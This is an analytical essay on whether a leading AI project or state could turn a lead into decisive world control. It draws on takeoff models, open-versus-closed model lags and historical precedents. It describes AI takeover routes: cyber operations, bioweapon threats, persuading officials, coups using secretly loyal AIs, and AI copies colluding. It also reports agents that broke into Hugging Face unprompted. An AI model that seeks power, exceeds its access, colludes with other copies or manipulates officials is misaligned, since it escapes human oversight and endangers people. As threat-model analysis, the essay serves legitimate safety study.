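A single winner may not require a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

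His argument begins with the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier in a war. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone in 1910. So a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have dominated them. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

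Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one for several years. The leading project would use everyone else's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it would always have the most ideas to work with, even if it made only a small share of all discoveries. Investors could fund it in the meantime. Leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still built its own bomb four years after the United States.

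He imagined a lead that narrows to six months and wrongly compared it to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years. Such a lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew his main argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered three seconds earlier, it is still only three seconds ahead.

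That happens in the two-project example, where each project makes all of its progress itself. If most of a project's progress comes from public discoveries, the time lead shrinks. Kokotajlo likened this to a strong wind that pushes both cars forward.

Suppose a follower gains 10 ideas a month and the leader has 30 secret ideas, so the follower is three months behind. Public research then speeds up until the follower gains 100 ideas a month. Even if the leader has doubled its stock to 60 secret ideas by then, the follower is only 18 days behind. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

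Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread over many projects makes a single winner less likely, almost the opposite of what he had argued before. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to win, but he gave no calculation for the 30% figure.

It is also unclear which kind of lead matters for power over others. When a reader suggested that it was the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. In the two-project example, a constant lag of three months produces a 35-fold advantage, so a follower can be at a large disadvantage even if it never falls further behind in time. The correction matters most where ideas flow freely, because the follower then closes the gap in time as well.

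### How far behind the rivals are

The easiest lag to measure is between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It was six months under a stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

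Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, which outscored it, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released.

Open models don't seem to be catching up. Epoch AI earlier estimated their lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

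The leading American companies are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. In April, Anthropic released a model about as good as OpenAI's best from six weeks earlier, and Meta released one about as good as OpenAI's best from two months earlier. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the scores are stronger evidence that the companies are close than that any one of them was ahead in a given week.

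The next table shows what lags of this size would mean on the path used in the two-project example.

| Lag | Leader's advantage at month 0 | Month 12 | Month 17 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (between leading companies) | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 6-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 months (open models in general) | 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 17-fold | 60-fold |
| 7 months (open models, cyber tasks) | 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 47-fold | 200-fold |

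All of these lags are much shorter than the 17 months the explosion takes to reach ten times its original pace, which by Bostrom's comparison counts against a single winner. But most of the improvement comes in the last few months, and a lag of two to seven months is long compared with that period.

The table also assumes that a developer of open models could automate its research as soon as its models were good enough. But the developer would also need enough chips to run millions of AI researchers. A company with far fewer chips than the leader would fall further behind than you would expect from its test scores.

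### What public releases can hide

Comparisons of released models miss whatever the companies are using internally. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its data include, without a score, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had announced but not released. Chan and colleagues point out that companies are the first to use the systems relevant to automating research, so a good deal of automation could happen before outsiders see it.

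A correction is simple if one knows how long each developer holds its models back:

true lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If one developer uses a closed model for four months before releasing it, and another uses an open model for only one month before release, then a measured lag of four months between the releases means a true lag of seven. If both developers wait equally long, the measured lag is right. Outsiders usually don't know the delays, so they can't tell these cases apart.

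The same problem affects the ranking of the leading companies. Google could lead the public ranking for two weeks because it released a model early, while OpenAI was already using a better one internally. Frequent changes at the top show that several companies can build similar models, but one of them could still have a private lead of a few months.

Scores on public tests also understate the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests whose questions are not public, perhaps because developers of open models work harder at raising scores on the public tests.

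Hidden leads could become more common as AI does more of the research. A model that only answers customers' questions earns nothing until it is on sale, but one that greatly speeds up research is useful to its developer before release, and releasing it helps competitors. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. A period with few impressive releases could therefore mean either that progress has stalled or that the leader has stopped showing it.

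### What brings the followers closer

Copying is the mildest way to catch up. A follower can buy access to the leader's model, collect many of its answers and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation. The follower can also learn from the leader's publications, or just from seeing that something works. Distillation brings a follower close to the model it copies but doesn't easily take it further, and the leader can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model private.

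Rivals can steal private models too. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that steals them has the leader's AI researchers as soon as it can run them. In the two-project example, a theft at month 17 would raise the follower's software quality from 30 to 320 at once. Copying a model this way is easier than copying the atomic bomb was, because the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after its spies delivered the plans, whereas a state that steals a model may already own the chips needed to run it.

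People disagree about how quickly a project could use what it steals from a rival. Bostrom thought that a project monitoring its rival closely might still need months to switch to the rival's approach. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader objected that a government with access to the code could simply run it. Another replied that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that the follower might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing.

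As progress speeds up, a delay of the same length leaves a rival further behind. If a stolen method always takes two months to reach the rival and start working, the rival is behind by a factor of 1.4 at today's pace, but by a factor of 6 at month 17. Successful spying limits the lag to two months, but the spies would also have to get faster to keep the leader's advantage small.

Staff who change employers carry ideas with them. Kokotajlo argued that AI progress depends on rare, very able people who talk to one another face to face, and concluded that rivals would find it hard to form a coalition and pool their research. This dependence also makes a leader vulnerable, because one person who leaves can give away a lot. If AIs come to do most of the research, fewer people will know the details, and such leaks may stop.

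A leader can also lose its lead by pausing, because rivals that keep working gain as much time as the pause lasts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused again in September and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

In the two-project example, a two-week pause on the first day would lower the leader's software quality by about 7%. The same pause at month 17 would leave it 8-fold ahead two weeks later, instead of 17-fold. A three-month pause at any point would end the lead. The leader is also the most likely to have a reason to pause, because it is the first to face the problems that more capable models bring.

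Finally, rivals can attack the leader. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive military lead could push other states to take or threaten pre-emptive action. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to strikes on data centres. The three expect this threat to deter states from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

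Sabotage can erase a short lead. If an attack ruins a three-month training run in its last week and the leader has no usable copy of the earlier work, the leader loses almost three months, which is the whole lead in the example.

A rival government would find it hard to know when to attack. At month 10 the leader is only twice as good as the follower, and a strike would look like an act of war over an ordinary commercial lead. By month 18 the leader might be able to protect itself. Waiting for clear evidence may leave a government only weeks to act, but striking without it risks attacking a project that was never going to improve explosively. The threat of attack restrains states more than it restrains companies within one country, which can sue or outbid each other but can't use military force.

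### What lets the leader pull away

Secrecy keeps the leader's ideas from helping its rivals, which removes the leader's part of the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison. But a company that sells nothing based on its best ideas earns less, and a rival that sells more can buy more chips. How long a leader can afford to keep its ideas secret depends on its investors, or on a government that pays instead. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that five years was possible, citing DeepMind, which was then losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Chip bills are far higher now, so a secretive leader would need much more patient backers.

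A larger share of the world's compute has a stronger effect than a head start. Suppose two companies start at the same level, but one has twice as many chips and so can run twice as many AI researchers. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, it progresses 1.6 times as fast. It then needs 19 months to reach a level that takes its rival 31 months, which gives it a one-year lead.

On the same assumptions, a rival that starts three months behind but has twice the chips overtakes the leader in less than five months. A small company that makes a breakthrough first is therefore in a weak position unless it can hide the breakthrough from larger companies. Extra chips would help less if work were duplicated or hard to coordinate, and more if progress depended on large experiments.

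Early use of better models is the mechanism closest to Yudkowsky's original idea. A follower can now often rent the leader's released models to speed up its own research. If the leader keeps a model to itself, the follower has to rely on weaker ones. Suppose this makes the follower half as fast as the leader. It then takes a year to make the progress that the leader makes in six months, so its lag grows instead of staying constant as it did in the two-project example.

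Success also attracts resources that help a leader stay ahead. Kokotajlo lists talented staff, investment, and data from a growing number of users in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He adds that big companies often slow their competitors down, such as by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market. But each of these advantages works best for a company whose lead is public, so a leader can't get the full benefit of both publicity and secrecy.

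For the sixth row of the worksheet, judging by releases, the lag is at most about two months between the leading companies and four to seven months for open models. Private leads may add a few months to either. If an intelligence explosion takes a year or more, several projects would probably go through it together, and the first would have a large advantage for about as long as the lag lasts. To stay ahead longer, it would need something that keeps slowing the others down or speeding itself up, most plausibly a much larger share of the chips combined with methods that nobody manages to steal.

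## Judging whether a lead would amount to control

In the example of two projects three months apart, the leader has at least a hundredfold advantage in software for about three months. It could run far more AI researchers than anyone else, but nobody would have to obey it yet. To gain control, it would have to use those researchers against people, companies and armed forces that could notice and respond.

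### Decisive advantage, singleton and major advantage

Whether a lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination, depends on the opposition. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from present and future attacks.

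Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but that long-run prediction is of little use for judging what AI will do in the next few years.

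A country could have a decisive advantage and never use it, and then no singleton would form. States could also form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having been far ahead.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) proposes a lower threshold, a "major" strategic advantage, which is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with this advantage might launch a plan too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. It might not want to rule the world, and could instead be trying to gain more freedom of action or protect itself from more powerful AIs. Evidence that an AI could do enormous harm is therefore evidence of a major advantage, but we need further evidence to conclude that it could govern anyone afterwards.

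### How large a lead would be enough

Nobody has worked out how large a lead would amount to control. Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would have to become 10,000 times as productive, but this assumes the team is competing with the whole world economy. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader objected that a project only has to overpower whoever could stop it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company was to steal the world's.

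A rival with nuclear weapons would be even harder to control. Suppose it has 300 warheads and the leader can disable each with 99% reliability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three warheads survive. At 99.9% reliability, the chance rises to 74%. The attempts may not be independent, because one flaw in a shared command system could disable every warhead at once. But the leader couldn't rehearse such an attack on the real system without risking discovery, and no one knows how reliable a 35-fold or even a 10,000-fold advantage in software would make it.

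A much smaller lead might be enough against opponents who are divided, fail to notice the danger or even help the leader. People who think a modest lead could be decisive therefore tend to argue from history.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, according to Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw*. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb. Its industry was also undamaged and produced more than a quarter of the world's output. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later.

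The atomic bomb helped to end the war with Japan, but the American monopoly on it won few concessions from the Soviet Union. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international body. They tightened their hold on eastern Europe, and in 1948 they blockaded West Berlin.

The United States could have tried to get more from its nuclear lead. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal, threatening the Soviet Union and, if necessary, striking first. One reader of Grace's summary thought this could have given the United States control of the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

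So we can't say whether the United States ever had a decisive advantage, because it never tried to use one. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, partly because human groups avoid large risks. A government would probably refuse a plan with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of its own destruction, but an AI that cared only about its influence over the far future might accept it. Unlike a bomb, an AI could also help to run a conquered country.

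The comparison also favours the leader too much, because the United States was a large state. Grace noted that a small group inside it would have struggled to dominate the world with the same weapons.

Events would also move faster. If technology advanced ten times as fast, four years of progress would take less than five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same factor to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours. People wouldn't think ten times faster, so rival governments would have very little time to agree on a response. The leader's own government would have the same difficulty, unless it let its AIs decide.

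### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in America are the best-known case of a small force taking over a much larger society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses them to argue that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology to take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city to a revolt, and came back with a large army of local allies who resented Aztec rule. By the summer of 1521 he had won. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace to a meeting with its emperor, captured him there, and then gave orders through him for months.

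The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Pizarro's plan resembled the one that had worked for Cortés, while the Incas had no experience of such an invader.

A reader objected that the conquests were mostly due to smallpox and other Old World diseases, which killed much of the population and threw the Aztec and Inca leadership into chaos. In Africa, where people were already immune to those diseases, Europeans made no comparable conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but took this back after reading three histories of the subject.

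His main reply is a third case, in which plague played no part. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. This weakens the disease explanation, but Afonso only wanted ports, so the case doesn't show that a force of that size could have ruled the empires behind them.

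At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army, which as a whole was about as large as the one it faced. This is good evidence that a small group can come to lead a winning coalition and then betray its partners, but much weaker evidence that it can defeat everyone else. Kokotajlo draws a similar conclusion for AI. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, which ends with the advisers somehow having become the real rulers.

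Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Even the successful conquerors did not keep what they had won. The Spanish crown soon replaced Cortés with its own officials, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the crown ended up in control. If these men are the precedent for an AI, the crown is the precedent for whoever supplies the AI with chips and legal authority.

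### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first, and for several decades no other country could match its factories or its navy. It used them to force open Chinese ports and to expand an empire that eventually held about a quarter of the world's people. But it never controlled the other large powers, and by the 1870s the United States had a bigger economy.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses Britain to estimate what an AI lead might do. It gives an eightfold increase in Britain's share of world output during the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar increase would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. The comparison only works if the increase applies to the ratio between a country's output and everyone else's, since eight times 25% is 200%. The American ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives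 8 to 3, or 73% of world output.

The eightfold figure may be too high. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, a threefold rise. The rise is about eightfold only if measured from around 1500, long before the steam engine. A threefold rise in the American ratio would make it 3 to 3, or exactly half of world output.

Britain lost its lead because other countries copied its machines. For decades it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton mill, and helped to build one in Rhode Island. But Britain's economy took decades to double, which gave other countries time to copy its machines. A country whose industry doubled every few months could double several times before a rival finished its first copied factory.

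### Cyber operations, new weapons and persuasion

A lead in software becomes power only when it affects people and things. In the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale suggests asking what materials any route to power needs, who could use it, how others could counter it, and how long the actor would need control of the AI. An employee who controls the AI for a few hours has fewer options than a general who controls it for a week.

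Cyber operations need the least preparation, since an attacker can start with only a computer. An AI that was much better than any human hacker might steal money, read its opponents' messages or shut down power grids. But the effect has to reach physical equipment, and its operators can disconnect it, switch to manual control or restore it from backups. When the NotPetya malware wiped the shipping company Maersk's network in 2017, staff rebuilt it in about ten days with the help of one server in Ghana that had been offline during a power cut.

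Defenders will also have AI. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields, attacks and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. The danger is greatest if the leader's model is far better than the defenders' during the weeks of the attack. Even then, a successful cyberattack mostly gives the attacker time, such as a week in which an army can't communicate, and someone still has to make use of it.

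New weapons usually need a factory or laboratory. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, biological weapons a laboratory where someone handles the organisms, and drones large supplies of motors, batteries and explosives. Suppliers can refuse orders, and intelligence agencies can watch the sites. An AI without robots would also need people to do the work, though they might not know what they were making.

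Biological weapons are the most worrying case because a small batch can have a very large effect. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. This asymmetry makes a major strategic advantage much easier to get than a decisive one. A pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people, but it wouldn't make the survivors obey. It could also kill the workers who run the AI's power plants and chip factories, whom the AI would need unless it already had enough robots to replace them. The AI might gain more by threatening to release a virus, but the states it threatened could respond by bombing its data centres.

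An AI that relies on persuasion gets people to act for it. It needs a way to reach the right person and something to offer, such as money, good advice or a convincing lie. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one way to threaten existing institutions. During the fastest part of an intelligence explosion, persuading one minister to postpone an inspection for a month might be enough, so the AI wouldn't need unlimited powers of persuasion.

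Important decisions usually involve several people, which makes it harder for an AI to gain control through persuasion. Colleagues can overrule a minister it has persuaded, rivals can use their own AI to make their case, and anyone it fails to persuade can report the attempt. Persuasion seems most dangerous when the AI asks for something its listener already wants, such as an advantage over a domestic opponent.

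### Taking over an institution from within

A state already has an army, a tax system and power plants, and a large company has data centres and staff. Whoever takes over such an institution doesn't have to build these things or defeat the institution in battle.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AIs that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader rather than to the law. Developers could give AIs secret loyalties. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

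All coups have needed human cooperation. In August 1991, the plotters in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power. Suppose that taking over a government requires 10,000 people to follow orders. If AI does 99% of their jobs and obeys the plotters, they need only 100 people, few enough to select for loyalty.

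A lead can become physical control only if the state has already put AI in charge of weapons, policing or administration. That normally takes years of procurement and training, so an intelligence explosion lasting a few months could be over before most armies had automated anything important. During those years, legislators, courts and officers can intervene, for example by requiring human approval for the use of force or by having independent auditors test whom the AI obeys. They may no longer be able to intervene once the AI does the work and nobody checks it.

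Seizing an AI company would take fewer people. Its chief executive, a handful of engineers or an AI with a hidden goal might redirect the company's models without telling anyone else. The government could still cut off the electricity, so this would work best if the company had already made the government depend on it.

An AI could also acquire power without a coup. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes AIs that gain a decisive advantage gradually because people keep handing control to them. In this scenario, as AI-run businesses become a larger part of the economy, others have a stronger incentive to develop AI and let it make decisions. This path is more plausible than a sudden takeover in some respects, because it requires neither a fast intelligence explosion nor a single leading project, but it is a different claim from one AI quickly coming to dominate alone.

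### Outgrowing everyone else

Growth would let a leader become dominant without attacking anyone. Suppose an actor produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every *d* years, while everyone else's output doubles every 20 years. The actor passes half of the total when

2^(t/d) = 99 × 2^(t/20)

which gives

t = 6.63 ÷ (1/d − 1/20)

The 6.63 is the number of times 1 has to double to reach 99. The next table shows the result for this actor and for larger ones.

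| Starting share of world output | Output doubles every year | Every quarter | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 years | 20 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 1.7 years | 5 months | 7 weeks |

Exponential growth makes a small starting share less of a handicap than one might expect. But 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, more than any company's annual sales. And if an automated industrial base could double in one year, as one estimate suggests, even the United States would fall in the first column.

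The table also assumes that nobody else speeds up. If the others start doubling at the same rate after a delay, the leader gains only the doublings that fit into that delay. An actor that starts with 1% needs 6.6 doublings. If its output doubled every year, it would need a lead of more than six years, and with a seven-month lead, its output would have to double about every month. An actor that starts with 25% needs only 1.6 doublings, which fit into seven months if output doubles about every four months.

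Forethought examines a stronger version in which growth itself accelerates, because output pays for more AI and robots. In the essay's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so if an economy of 40 units grows at 4% a year, one of 60 units grows at 6%. The larger economy pulls further ahead even if both have the same technology, and eventually produces more than 99% of total output.

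If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with one another, they act as a larger economy with 75% and outgrow the United States. A single country therefore needs more than 50% of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

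No country makes everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reproduce ASML's knowledge of how to print chips before it could make more chips. In one illustrative case, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, but a country that had produced more than half of the total stays ahead. Forethought argues that a government might accept such a loss if its economy then doubled in a year or less, and that it could also cut its trade ties gradually.

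The objection the essay takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Someone can take apart any robot or chip on sale, and other developers can distill any AI they can pay to use. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by directing production abroad. German factories might then make robots that build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A group that had seized the government in a coup might make that effort, and so might an alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

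In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader thought diffusion would be a weaker obstacle, because leaks through spies and staff would stop once AIs did all the sensitive work. He concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. His conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, and a small nation about to overtake the world would give others strong reasons to attack or embargo it.

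Could a company do it? Forethought calls this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other productive equipment than everyone else, and the world has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its equipment would have to double every month:

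$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The essay bets against this because it expects equipment to double about once a year just after AI reaches human level. Its author later added that the AI available after a software explosion would be more capable, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The government could stop the company at any time during those nine months and would have strong security reasons to do so.

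Producing most of the world's output would not amount to controlling the world. North Korea produces well under a tenth of a percent of world output, and its nuclear weapons are one reason much richer countries don't invade it. A country with 99% of output could probably build defences that made a small arsenal useless, but it would have to build them before a frightened rival used its weapons. Forethought deliberately leaves military responses out of its analysis.

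Growth in space might make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would remain far richer even after others had copied its technology. Claiming that energy would require a huge space industry, and other countries could race to claim their own share. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

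### What "alone" means

An AI without human backers starts with no legal right to its chips, money or electricity. It has to steal them, earn them under a false identity or persuade people to provide them, and people can take them away if they discover the AI. An AI that works for a state gets these resources openly, and police protect its data centres. The estimates for growth and weapons therefore apply mainly to an AI with backers.

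If a government can still inspect such an AI, change its goals and switch it off, the government is in charge. If officials simply approve what the AI proposes because they no longer understand the alternatives, control may have passed to the AI even though the official arrangements are the same. The most plausible way for an AI to dominate "alone" is probably to start with backers and later stop needing them, as Cortés did with his allies.

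It is also unclear whether many copies of an AI count as one agent. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without having a decisive advantage, because they might belong to different owners. If 10,000 companies rent the same model, its copies may compete with one another on behalf of those companies, and the model would be doing most of the world's work without anyone having taken over.

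The copies could still share a goal that their owners didn't give them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that agents can work together without being asked to, but people discovered the break-in and traced it to the agents within about ten days.

More capable agents may be harder to catch, and ten days is a long time if an AI can do serious damage in two. But a single copy can expose a large conspiracy by reporting the others. This protection is less reliable for AIs than for people, because if the copies all reason the same way and one keeps quiet, the others probably will too.

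Finally, several AIs might form a single order by bargaining. Suppose two AIs compete for resources worth 100 units. A war would destroy 20, and the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, the stronger one gets 48 from fighting and the weaker one 32. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 48 and 68 is therefore better for both than war. Bostrom allows for singletons that form in a similar way. For instance, enough agents might adopt a code of favouring others who follow it that joining becomes in the holdouts' interest.

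A bargain like this has to be enforceable. If the stronger AI will be ten times stronger next month, it has little reason to honour today's split, and the weaker one may prefer to fight while it still can. Forethought describes a related problem among people. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. AIs might solve the problem if they could prove what they will do, perhaps by letting each other inspect their code. Nobody has shown that this works for systems as complex as today's models.

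If the AIs did reach such a bargain, no single AI would dominate, but people could be just as powerless as if one did. The bargain could also include humans, if they still controlled enough chips, factories and weapons to be worth bargaining with.

The last row of the worksheet needs two entries, depending on whether the AI has backers. An AI without backers is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage within days or weeks, because it would depend on people and factories it doesn't control. A major advantage is easier to imagine, particularly through biological weapons. A state several months ahead during the steepest part of an intelligence explosion would have a much better chance of a decisive advantage, but it would have to disarm or deter nuclear rivals before they reacted. There is no good estimate of how likely it would be to succeed.
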